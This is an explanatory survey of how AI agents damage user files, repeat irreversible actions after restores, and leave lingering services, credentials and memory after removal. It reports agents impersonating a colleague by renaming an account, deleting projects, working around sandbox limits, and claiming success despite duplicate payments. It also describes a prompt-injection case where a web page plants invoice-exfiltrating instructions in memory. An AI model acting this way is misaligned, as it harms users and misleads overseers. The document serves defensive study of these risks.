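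Agents sometimes change things that few people would think to list in advance. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a test in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Someone listing the expected changes beforehand might have included the code folder and the server, but probably not the chat system's user accounts.

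### The user's work inside the permitted area

Perfect prediction would still leave the user's files at risk. Even if B contained only the sales report, the agent could ruin it.

A portable program's data folder is easier to discard than an agent's workspace. *PortableApps.com Format* requires the program or its launcher to be able to recreate the `Data` folder if it goes missing. The user would lose their settings and anything else kept there, but the program would still start. An agent's harness cannot recreate a report that exists only in the workspace.

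In the stale-instruction tests, all the lines Codex removed were in projects it had been asked to work on, so a boundary around each project would not have prevented any of the deletions.

Version control software such as Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project, often gives programmers some protection. But Zhong and colleagues point out that Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. They also note that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can overwrite or delete. Many people who use agents for office work have no version control, so they need a backup or a staging layer to provide the protection that the boundary can't.

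### A study of 290 public reports

The best evidence on where agents do damage comes from Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, where people report software faults. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports covered 13 harnesses, with the most about Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

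They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. To label the reports, they analysed 100 by hand and defined categories for impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290, and they compared its labels with their own on those 100. They reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went.

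The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that didn't give the relevant detail, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Inside the project 58%, outside it 42% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |
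| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |

The 42% outside the project consists of system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%). Limiting writes to the project folder would have prevented much of the damage to files, though it wouldn't have stopped an agent from reading a secret. But agents often had good reasons to work outside that folder. Programs read settings in the home directory, package managers write to shared folders, and people work across several directories. While installing a tool server, one agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, losing all the user's server configurations and access tokens.

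The 58% inside the project matters just as much, because a boundary around the project would have prevented none of it. Of the cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, such as work the user hadn't saved in Git or personal files with no backup.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports, and many reports had more than one. The model contributed to 168, most often by taking an action that didn't match what the user wanted. The harness contributed to 218. In some of those, a rule covered one of the agent's tools but not another that could reach the same file. In others, a filter checked a command's wording but missed its effect.

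Forty-one reports involved sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work. Some blocked legitimate work, including test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Others exposed files that the agent then deleted or leaked. Only the blocked work is clearly a failure to foresee what the task needed. Because the 41 reports combine both problems, they are better evidence that sandboxes can be too strict or too loose than that either problem is common.

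The researchers found rigid policies in 130 reports. Loose policies allowed damage, while strict ones led people to turn the protection off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### How often it happens

These reports can't show how often an agent run causes harm, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. If the 158 incidents came from a million runs, the rate would be about one in 6,300. If they came from a billion, it would be about one in 6.3 million. Both figures leave out harm that nobody noticed or reported.

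The percentages have a similar weakness, because someone who loses a whole drive is more likely to write about it than someone who restores a file in a minute. The share of permanent losses is therefore probably too high. Claude Code's 97 reports also don't show that it is more dangerous than Codex, since it may have had more users or a busier issue tracker.

Controlled tests have a known number of runs, so they can show how often an agent makes changes nobody asked for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes during routine coding tasks. When Claude Code with the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a missing function, it created unrequested files in 4.7% of runs, altered unrelated files in 1% and deleted none. According to a model that judged the logs, it also made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages, in 9.8% of runs.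 In tasks about deleting files and moving code between them, the open-source agent OpenHands with GPT-5 deleted files unnecessarily in 16.5% of runs. Most of these changes would only be a nuisance, and newer models may do better.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found, more reassuringly, that coding agents rarely tried to cross four boundaries, including a blocked network address and a tempting destructive shortcut. But these boundaries were built for a test, and the result is weak evidence about an agent that changes a shared folder because its task seems to need it.

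### If the boundary is fixed and the prediction is wrong

Supporters of sandboxes are right that a wrong guess about the agent does no damage outside the boundary. The same reasoning applies to a contract that states at the start which actions a task allows. Such a contract would have stopped the agent from renaming its account even if nobody had foreseen it. Wang and colleagues used a model to analyse 95 failed runs. It classified 67% of them as runs where contracts and scope rules fixed at the start could have caught the error, but nobody reran the tasks to check.

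But a wrong guess may still leave the agent unable to finish its task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Their strictest policy let agents write only to working folders, temporary folders and their own settings and caches. It also removed administrator rights and limited internet access to a list of 205 domains. They used the policy unchanged for every task.

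Before testing the agents, the researchers tried the benchmark's own solution to each task under this policy. It still worked for 50 tasks. They had to find a different solution for another 32, and the remaining seven were impossible because they required something the policy prohibited.

| Tasks | Success without limits | Success under the policy | Cost relative to no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whose usual solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
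| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

On the 50 tasks that fitted the policy, agents succeeded slightly less often, which could be chance. On the 32 that didn't, they failed more often and cost much more to run, but seldom gave up. In the two tasks that the researchers studied most closely, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building blocked tools from source. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so telling them at the start might avoid some of that cost.

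The policy limited files, networks and administrator rights together, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the list of writable places. The blocked actions give a rough idea. Among 2,051 runs with complete logs, the file limits blocked something in 158 (about 8%), the network limits in 500, and the limits on administrator rights in 283. The places an agent writes to may therefore be easier to list than the addresses it contacts. The 8% could be too low, though, because an agent refused administrator rights may have been about to change system files.

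### Widening permissions as the work proceeds

The list of places an agent may change doesn't have to be complete at the start if someone can extend it during the run, as YoloFS allows for files outside the project. In its 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed no approvals for work inside the project and about 0.9 per task for work outside it. Requests in such simple tasks are easy to judge, but a request to change a shared component halfway through a long repair would be harder. However, in 80 of the 290 public reports, people had set their agents to proceed without asking.

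*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) combines a preset list of 60 permissions with a model that rules on anything the list doesn't cover. The model checks whether an action is safe and whether the task needs it, so it can allow a change in one task and refuse it in another. For example, an agent has to edit a startup file in the home directory to add a folder to the system's search path, but it has no reason to touch that file when updating a project's description. A fixed list would have to allow the edit in both tasks or refuse it in both.

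Joos and Pradel's results show that most of an agent's activity is routine. An average task produced about 28,000 requests to the operating system, most of them harmless reads. The preset list settled 96.7% of these requests, and remembered decisions settled nearly all the rest, which left about eight per task for the model. Yet when they used the list alone, agents completed only 8.2% of tasks, compared with 72.9% when the model could add permissions. This comparison overstates the case against fixed lists, because their list didn't let agents write to the project they were supposed to fix, which any sensible boundary for a coding task would allow.

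Letting a model widen the list brings back some of the risk. With the preset list alone, none of 340 planted attacks succeeded. With the model, 10.6% did, compared with almost all when nothing supervised the agent. In two cases, the model had approved a harmless action and extended that approval to a whole folder, so the approval later covered an action by the attacker.

An agent can also keep permissions after it no longer needs them. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes granting access for one part of a task and withdrawing it when that part is finished, for instance when a particular test passes. In the chart example, the agent could write to the shared package folder only during the installation. This limits later mistakes, but the installation could still replace the component that another program needs.

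### Tasks that suit a fixed list

Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. Someone can write a good list when the inputs, the tools and the place for the results are all settled beforehand. Examples include:

- reading a set of documents and writing a summary to a new file
- converting a folder of images and saving the copies elsewhere
- fixing a fault in a project whose tools and libraries are already installed in a container.

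In the first two, the agent can have read-only access to the originals, which also protects the user's work. The third still puts the project's own files at risk.

A fixed list works poorly for tasks that include working out what needs to change. Someone who asks an agent to repair a broken installation, set up a new computer or find out why a program keeps crashing can't say in advance which files the task will involve.

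Davidovich and colleagues' figure of 50 out of 89 is the closest thing to an estimate of how common the suitable tasks are. It comes from one benchmark of difficult command-line work under one policy, so applying it to office work or to coding in general would be a mistake.

A better measurement would use a representative sample of the tasks people give agents. For each task, researchers would fix B before the run, then let the agent work in a disposable copy of the computer that records every write. The result would be the share of successful runs in which W ⊆ B. Each task would need many runs, because a single run shows only one of the write sets the agent might produce.

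Researchers would also need to know which of the writes outside B were necessary. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a test for the permissions that a project's instruction files request. The test withholds a permission and checks whether the agent can still produce a program that passes the task's tests. If it can, the task didn't need that permission. Applied to writes, the same test would separate tasks that need a longer list from those in which the agent made writes it could have avoided.

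Even if an agent stayed inside the list in every one of 100 runs, its true rate of going outside could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. For a company that runs the task 10,000 times a day, the boundary could then block something the agent tries to do in up to about 300 runs a day.

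## Whether effects that have left the machine can be undone

Restoring the host to an earlier state doesn't unsend an email, return a payment or make a disclosed password secret again. If people could reverse such effects as reliably as they can discard staged file changes, they could worry less about how much authority an agent has. Otherwise, safeguards have to apply before the agent acts.

### Settling a decision before acting on it

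Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Fault-tolerant systems save copies of a program's state, called checkpoints, and return to the latest one after a crash. This works well inside the system because the program can redo whatever it lost. But if a cash machine hands over $100 and the bank's computer then crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the withdrawal, the account shows the full balance again even though the customer still has the cash.

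The output commit problem arises when a system that may roll back has to release output it can't take back. The system has to save its state permanently before it releases the output, so that no later recovery undoes the decision behind it. For example, a bank should permanently record a withdrawal before its cash machine hands over the notes. This briefly delays each output.

Agent software mostly lacks this safeguard. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems that save and restore agents. Some restore only the agent's conversation and task progress, some the workspace, and some a whole virtual machine with its running programs. None had a general mechanism for tying external effects to checkpoints. In a demonstration with the LangGraph toolkit, an agent paid the same invoice twice after a restore, although the user had approved only one payment.

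### A payment, a restore and a second payment

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. Suppose the account holds $2,000. The agent makes up a reference number, which the bank uses to recognise duplicate payments. The agent then crashes while fetching a receipt.

| Event | The agent's record | The bank's record |
|---|---|---|
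| The harness saves a checkpoint | Payment still to make | Balance $2,000 |
| The agent pays Bob | Paid, reference A | Payment A, balance $1,500 |
| The agent crashes and the harness restores the checkpoint | Payment still to make | Payment A, balance $1,500 |
| The agent pays Bob again | Paid, reference B | Payments A and B, balance $1,000 |

The bank has no reason to refuse the second payment. It has received two valid requests with different references, and people sometimes pay the same person twice.

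An idempotency key is a reference sent with a request. If the same key arrives twice, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. Engineers can have an ordinary program save its key and send an identical request after a restart, but an agent's model writes the request anew and may choose a new key or change other details. According to Zheng and colleagues, this can happen even with the model's randomness turned off, because small rounding differences in the hardware can lead to different text.

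One experiment tested this problem using Claude Code, with the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The checkpoint came just before the payment, the worst point for it, so the trials show that a badly timed restore can cause a duplicate payment but don't measure how often such restores happen.

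After a restore, an agent may also regain a single-use approval that it has already used. A simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it refused any that were reused.

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log and applies a replay-or-fork rule:

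- **Replay.** If the request means the same as an earlier one and differs only in details such as the reference number, ACRFence returns the earlier result without repeating the action.
- **Fork.** If the request differs in substance, for example in who receives the money, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier action. The request can go ahead only as an explicit new branch of the work.

In the example, the agent would get the result of payment A, and Bob would receive only $500.

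Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem in experiments but did not evaluate an implementation of ACRFence. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could deceive it. Two genuine $500 instalments would be hard to judge, because the second would look much like a repeat of the first.

### Fixed keys and waiting

If every service accepted idempotency keys, the harness could attach them itself and wouldn't need a model to compare requests. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested keys on a related fault, where a request times out and the agent doesn't know whether it took effect. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing and email. The tests included no restores, so the agents still had a record of what they had tried.

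When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action 0.5% of the time. Checking didn't help when the first request was still on its way, because the agent found no payment and sent another, and then both arrived. The same models caused duplicates in 56% of these runs.

If the delay is short and known, it works to wait before the check. In one test, the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours. With a wait of up to an hour, agents finished without a duplicate in 84% of runs, averaging about 50 simulated minutes. When every service accepted keys and software attached them automatically, agents finished without a duplicate in 94% of runs, in about 1.5 minutes.

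None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry.

This suggests a remedy for the payment to Bob. If the harness chose the key before saving the checkpoint and attached it to every attempt, the bank would recognise the second payment as a duplicate. However, Li didn't test restores, and the remedy works only if the service accepts keys. In the original version of the simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that could create duplicates accepted a key.

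### Offsetting an action

A new action, such as a refund, may compensate for one that can't be undone. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem used this idea in the saga, a method for handling long database tasks. A saga splits a task into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating one.

Let T₁, T₂, … be the steps and C₁, C₂, … their compensations. If step T_j fails, the system works backwards through the steps that had succeeded:

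*C_{j−1}, …, C₂, C₁*

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of agents. If one agent books a train, another books a hotel, and a third fails to book the flight, the system cancels the hotel and then the train. SagaLLM records each action and its compensation separately from the models' conversations, because a model can lose track of earlier steps in a long exchange. It also records which steps depend on which, so it can work out what a failure affects. Separate agents check the work, since models are unreliable at catching their own errors.

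Compensation may return the travel plan to its original state, which is how Chang and Geng describe success, but it doesn't restore everything outside the plan. The hotel may keep a fee, or it may have turned away another guest while it held the room. In Li's tests, a duplicate still counted if the agent later compensated for it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

Compensation also begins only when a step fails or someone notices a mistake. A payment to the wrong supplier can succeed without an error message. Li's agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs in which they caused a duplicate.

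Research on agents that keep information between sessions has paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found that only 27 provided any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Those mechanisms variously restore an agent's stored information, compensate for a half-finished task or, most rarely, undo an external effect.

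The figure of 27 is an estimate. When two coders independently labelled a sample, they agreed on 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap between 27 and 269. But the survey covers research on persistent agents, and commercial services may offer more ways to cancel or refund than the survey suggests.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose that developers state in advance how far someone could reverse each action. They define five classes, each with a suggested policy:

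| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a limited and known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
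| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation | Never act without approval |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A backup of a web page meets the first condition, but if a visitor has already read the changed page, restoring the old version doesn't make the action reversible.

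These criteria can be used to sort six common agent actions:

| Action | Exact undo | Compensation | Who must grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Yes, from a saved copy | Not needed | The user |
| Delete a record in an online service | Only if the service kept a copy | Sometimes, by entering it again | The service |
| Book a hotel room | No | Cancellation, perhaps for a fee | The hotel |
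| Pay a supplier | No | A refund | The supplier, or sometimes the bank |
| Send an email | No | None, though a correction may help | Nobody can recall what the recipient has read |
| Reveal a password | No | None, though a new password prevents further use | Nobody can make the reader forget it |

The first action is the only one the user can always reverse without help, given a saved copy. Some mail services offer an "undo send" button, but it works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it.

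Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that could change something, they put 115, or 57%, in R4. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. One difficulty was deciding whether an incidental notification, such as an alert sent when a record changes, counts as disclosure.

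In one test of an undo method, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but destroyed the other person's row. In another test, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An undo command is therefore weak evidence that an action is reversible unless someone has tested it under realistic conditions.

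### Refusing actions with a low reversibility score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn reversibility into a number and block low-scoring actions before they happen. For each tool, a person writes down what could reverse its effects and how confident they are, as a weight *w* between 0 and 1. There are five tiers:

- An exact inverse scores *w*.
- An inverse that works only under certain conditions scores *w* if those conditions hold, and 0 otherwise.
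- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is a number for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that permanently uses something up scores 0.
- An action with an irreversible external effect scores 0.

If reversing an action takes several steps, the weakest step sets the score:

*φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the recovery sequence π*

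Suppose the person is 90% confident that a cancellation would work, and the loss is 0.1. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, just above POLAR's cutoff of 0.80. If the recovery also required recalling an email, that step would score 0, and so would the whole sequence.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six did worse in the shop, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges. These are ordinary requests that customers want completed whether or not they can be reversed.

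Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model, a version that accepted only exact inverses gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The airline tools had no exact inverses, so this version refused almost every change. The gain may have come from stopping a weak model from making changes. The scores also don't measure prevented harm, because Kang and colleagues didn't label which blocked actions would have been harmful.

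A low score is therefore a good reason to have someone check an action, but not to refuse one the user has asked for.

### The comparison with a portable email program

If someone runs a portable email program from a USB stick, sends a message and then deletes the program's folder, the recipient will still have the message. The designers of portable software promise to leave the host as they found it, but nobody expects them to remove sent messages from other people's inboxes. It would be unfair to hold agents to a stricter standard on this point.

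The important difference is who decides to send. In an email program, the user chooses the recipient and presses send, so every message has had at least one person's attention. An agent can make many such decisions from a single request, and the user may see only its final report. In the gym case, the user hadn't approved removing a stranger from the waiting list.

Restarting an agent also differs from restarting a crashed email program, which normally waits for its user to write the next message. A restored agent continues with its task and may repeat the decision that caused the trouble. Wang and colleagues used a model to analyse 95 failed runs. According to that analysis, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have carried it into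 the next attempt. External effects would make recovery harder still, and the sample contained almost none.

### Queuing external actions for approval

One remedy for unreviewed decisions is to hold every external action in a queue until a person approves it. This also addresses the output commit problem, because nothing leaves the machine without that approval.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often approval rules would interrupt an agent by applying them to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their main rule required approval for anything in R2 or above, and for any use of a tool that could send data out after the agent had read data. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the rule would have triggered 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, about 85% would have paused at least once.

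The delay depends on how quickly someone answers. Li's simulated human operator took 15 minutes, so an average of 1.6 requests per run would add about 24 minutes. That hardly matters for a report due the next morning, but someone booking a flight could lose the last seat in that time.

The recorded runs also included 29 attacks in which the researchers could identify the harmful action:

| Rule | Requests in the 1,209 runs without an attack | Harmful actions paused |
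|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about every change, but not about reading | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| The main rule | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The main rule caught the extra 11 because it treated fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data. Asking less often saved time but let more of the attacks through. The figures measure only where an agent would have paused, not whether a person would have refused. People could get used to approving requests without much attention, as with Claude Code's permission prompts.

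A workable queue would treat actions according to how reversible they are. The user could approve a budget in advance for bookings that the agent can cancel cheaply. The agent could hold messages that don't need an immediate reply so the user can review them together. The user would decide separately on each payment to a new recipient and each disclosure of private information. For a negotiation, such as over a hotel price, the user would have to approve every message or let the agent negotiate alone within a limit.

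The queue also has to keep records outside the agent's checkpoints. Otherwise, a restore could bring back an approval that the agent has already used, as in the LangGraph demonstration. With separate records, the queue could mark the approval for Bob's $500 as used and show the first payment to whoever reviews the second.

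## What is left when an agent is removed

Deleting the folder or virtual machine an agent ran in may not stop the agent. The traces a portable application leaves mostly do nothing, but an agent can leave a running service, a login that still works, or a saved note that changes what happens in the next session. The third question is therefore whether deleting an agent's environment also removes the agent's influence.

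OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer, and its developers document removal in unusual detail. Users message it through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can send email, control a browser and run commands. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes OpenClaw's central part, the Gateway, as an always-on service that passes messages to the agent and runs its tools.

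### Uninstalling OpenClaw

According to OpenClaw's *Uninstall*, the command `openclaw uninstall` offers four separate choices:

- the service, meaning the Gateway's registration with the operating system
- the state directory, normally `~/.openclaw`, with settings, credentials and conversations
- the workspace, with the agent's memory files and whatever else it saves there
- the Mac app.

The prompt preselects only the service. A user who accepts this default keeps the credentials, conversations and memory on disk. Even if the user selects all four options, the command-line program can remain, and the user then removes it with the package manager that installed it.

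The default workspace is inside the state directory. The uninstaller keeps the workspace if the user selects only the state, but deleting `~/.openclaw` by hand destroys both. Someone used to portable software could easily lose work this way.

OpenClaw can also leave small changes in shared places, such as lines in the shell's startup file and entries in the search path. The developers advise users to remove a search path entry only if no other command uses it. On a Mac, the Gateway's log is in the user's `Library` folder, outside the state directory.

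### How the service outlives the program

If a user skips the uninstaller and deletes only the program, the Gateway may keep running. The developers give separate instructions for this case.

The Gateway can keep running after its program is removed because the operating system manages it as a service. On macOS and Linux, the system starts the Gateway from a small registration file outside the state directory. On Windows, it uses a scheduled task. Removing the program with a package manager leaves the file or task in place. A process that is already running has its code in memory, so it can continue after the program's files are gone, at least until it has to restart.

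The service may run from a different copy than the one the user deleted. OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS* warns that the terminal command and the running Gateway can belong to different installations, even if their version numbers match.

Newer versions reduce the risk on Macs. After a fresh setup, the Gateway starts and stops with the app unless the user turns on the option to run it in the background. With that option on, the Gateway keeps running after the app quits. According to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, a Mac user has to add `--disable` to the stop command to keep the Gateway off after a reboot.

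A leftover service matters more than a leftover file because the Gateway can still receive messages and start scheduled jobs as long as it is running and its credentials work. The uninstaller therefore tries to stop the service first. If it can't, it leaves the state and workspace in place, which avoids deleting files a running agent may be using.

### Logins that still work

*ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies agents, notes that OpenClaw stores keys and login tokens as plain text in its configuration and environment files. Deleting the state directory removes the copies there, but the services that issued the tokens still accept them.

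Frulloni, in *How to Uninstall OpenClaw Completely*, says the most commonly missed step is revoking OpenClaw's access in Google, Slack, Discord and any other connected service. Until users do this, anyone who finds a token in an old backup may be able to use it. OpenClaw's developers suggest that users who might want the state again make a backup before uninstalling, and that backup may contain working credentials.

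Revoking access doesn't delete what the agent has already created. Slack's command-line tool, for example, can uninstall an app from a team "without deleting the app or its data".

Ordinary software can leave credentials behind too. The command-line tool for SonarQube, a code-checking service, stores them in the operating system's keychain. SonarSource, its developer, tells anyone who deletes the program before running its reset command to find and remove the entries by hand. A personal agent differs mainly in how many credentials it can leave, since its user may have connected email, chat, a calendar and several other accounts.

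Credentials that expire by themselves would help. Ding and colleagues describe a protocol in which an agent's delegated access ends within a fixed time after the process that granted it stops sending signals. If services supported this, shutting down that process would eventually end the access, even if the user forgot to revoke it.

### An inventory of residue

The table shows what an agent like OpenClaw can leave behind. "The folder" means the state directory with the default workspace inside it.

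| What may remain | Does deleting the folder remove it? | Who can remove it | Does portable software leave the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program files | Only if the installer put them there | The user, often with a package manager | No, they are in its own folder |
| Startup services | No | The user, with the uninstaller or system tools | Not normally |
| Memory and conversations | Yes, except for backups and some logs | The user | Its saved settings go with its folder |
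| Credentials | Only the local copies | The service that issued them, usually at the user's request | Sometimes, if the user signed in to an online service |
| Files made for the user | Only those in the workspace | The user | Yes, if the user saved them elsewhere |
| Settings the agent changed | No | The user, if someone knows the old values | Not normally, because it restores them on closing |
| Scheduled jobs | Only those in OpenClaw's own scheduler | The user | Not normally |
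| Records in online services | No | The service or the recipient, if anyone | Yes, such as sent email |

Portable software leaves some of the same things, but its user usually knows where they are. An agent's user may have to discover them.

OpenClaw's scheduler keeps its jobs in the state database and runs them only while the Gateway is running, so removing the service stops them. An agent that can run shell commands could also schedule jobs through the operating system, and those would keep running after OpenClaw is removed.

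Online services can also hold part of the setup. OpenClaw's *Automations* explains how to start the agent when new email arrives in Gmail. In the manual setup, the user creates a message channel in Google Cloud and gives Gmail permission to publish to it. Deleting files from the user's computer doesn't remove the channel or the permission.

Gruber and Hilgert tested how predictable such traces are. They installed a February 2026 version of OpenClaw in a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action, and compared successive copies. The harness's own files, including its settings and credential stores, appeared in the same places every time. What the agent wrote varied, even when the researchers held constant everything they could control.

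For example, the same request for a reminder could produce either a scheduled job or a new line in `HEARTBEAT.md`, a list of tasks that the agent checks periodically. The job was in the state directory and the list was in the workspace. A user who deleted the state directory but kept the workspace would have removed the scheduled job but not the line in `HEARTBEAT.md`.

### Memory as residue that acts

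A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions by itself, so OpenClaw stores memory in text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, each session begins by loading files with the agent's instructions, its persona and the user's preferences. Private sessions also load `MEMORY.md`, a file of long-term facts and decisions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) explains that the agent updates many of these files itself as it learns.

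*ZoneClaw* (2026) expresses the start of a session as a simple formula. If M is the saved text, u is the user's request and ∥ means joining two pieces of text, the model starts with:

*C₀ = M ∥ u*

Text the agent saved from a web page last month appears in the same input as today's request. A single bad entry can affect every later session that loads it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare printers. One shop's web page contains hidden instructions for agents to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address. The agent saves the instruction in `MEMORY.md` as if it were the user's preference. A week later, the user asks it to send an invoice. The web page is no longer in the conversation, but the note is, and nothing in it shows that it came from a stranger.

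If the user notices something odd, most of the obvious remedies won't help:

| What the user does | What happens to the note |
|---|---|
| Starts a new session | The agent can load it again |
| Rewinds the conversation to before the printer search | It stays in `MEMORY.md` |
| Uninstalls the service and program, then reinstalls them | It stays in the workspace, and the agent can load it again |
| Deletes the state but keeps the workspace | The same |
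| Deletes the workspace | It disappears, unless the user restores a backup |

An honest mistake would persist in the same way. If the agent had misread an email and saved the wrong address for the accountant, a reinstalled copy could still use that address.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment that resembles the printer example. A web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. Anthropic's engineers expect this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions. The planted text could be in product memory, a project's instruction file, a mounted workspace or the state of a scheduled agent. The engineers think software that checks this material at startup will have to become more common.

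An agent's memory and a portable program's saved settings both survive an upgrade and affect the next run, but they differ most in how much they can affect. The program's code limits what each setting can do, so a font size setting can only change the font size, while a sentence in an agent's memory can influence any action the agent is able to take.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's memory often failed to carry over between sessions in experiments early that year, though the researchers expected rapid improvement. OpenClaw stores its memory in plain text files, so a user can open them and delete a suspicious line.

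But users may not know what the agent has stored. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation. Deleting one line may also leave copies in summaries, search indexes, conversation logs or skills that the agent derived from it. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, deleting a conversation only renamed its file. OpenClaw's developers recommend backing up the workspace to a private online repository, which normally keeps earlier versions of each file.

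### What rewinding a conversation leaves in place

Some harnesses let users return a conversation to an earlier point. This looks like an undo command, but the conversation is only one of the places where an agent keeps or changes information. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish four:

- the working context, which is the text the model currently uses
- the session history, a fuller record of the run
- persistent memory, which later sessions can load
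- the environment, including files, programs and web pages.

Rewinding changes the first, and sometimes the second. In the printer example, the model would no longer have the shop's page in its context, but the note would still be in memory. A complete recovery has to restore all four, and may also have to compensate for any invoice the agent has already sent.

The server that runs the model may also keep a cache of intermediate calculations from text it has already processed, to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open models in which calculations left over from abandoned text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although that text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

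This should rarely matter after an agent is uninstalled, because the problem occurs only if the server session stays open after the rewind. But it is a reason not to assume that an agent has forgotten something just because the text is gone from the conversation.

### What a disposable agent gives up

The simplest way to avoid residue is to give the agent a new environment for every task and delete it afterwards. Claude.ai's temporary containers work roughly like this. The agent then can't carry a planted note from one task to the next, but it also loses its record of the user's preferences, the project's layout and its previous mistakes.

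Many people use a personal agent because it remembers these things. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save notes. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, also preserves memory. According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, agents' workspaces survive a sandbox restart and are included in snapshots. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach but isn't meant to erase its memory.

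Some of what an agent leaves behind is work its user wanted. Undoing everything the agent did would bring back the bugs a coding agent fixed or delete the reports an office agent wrote. A user who says "remove the agent" usually wants it to stop running and lose its access, but wants to keep the finished work.

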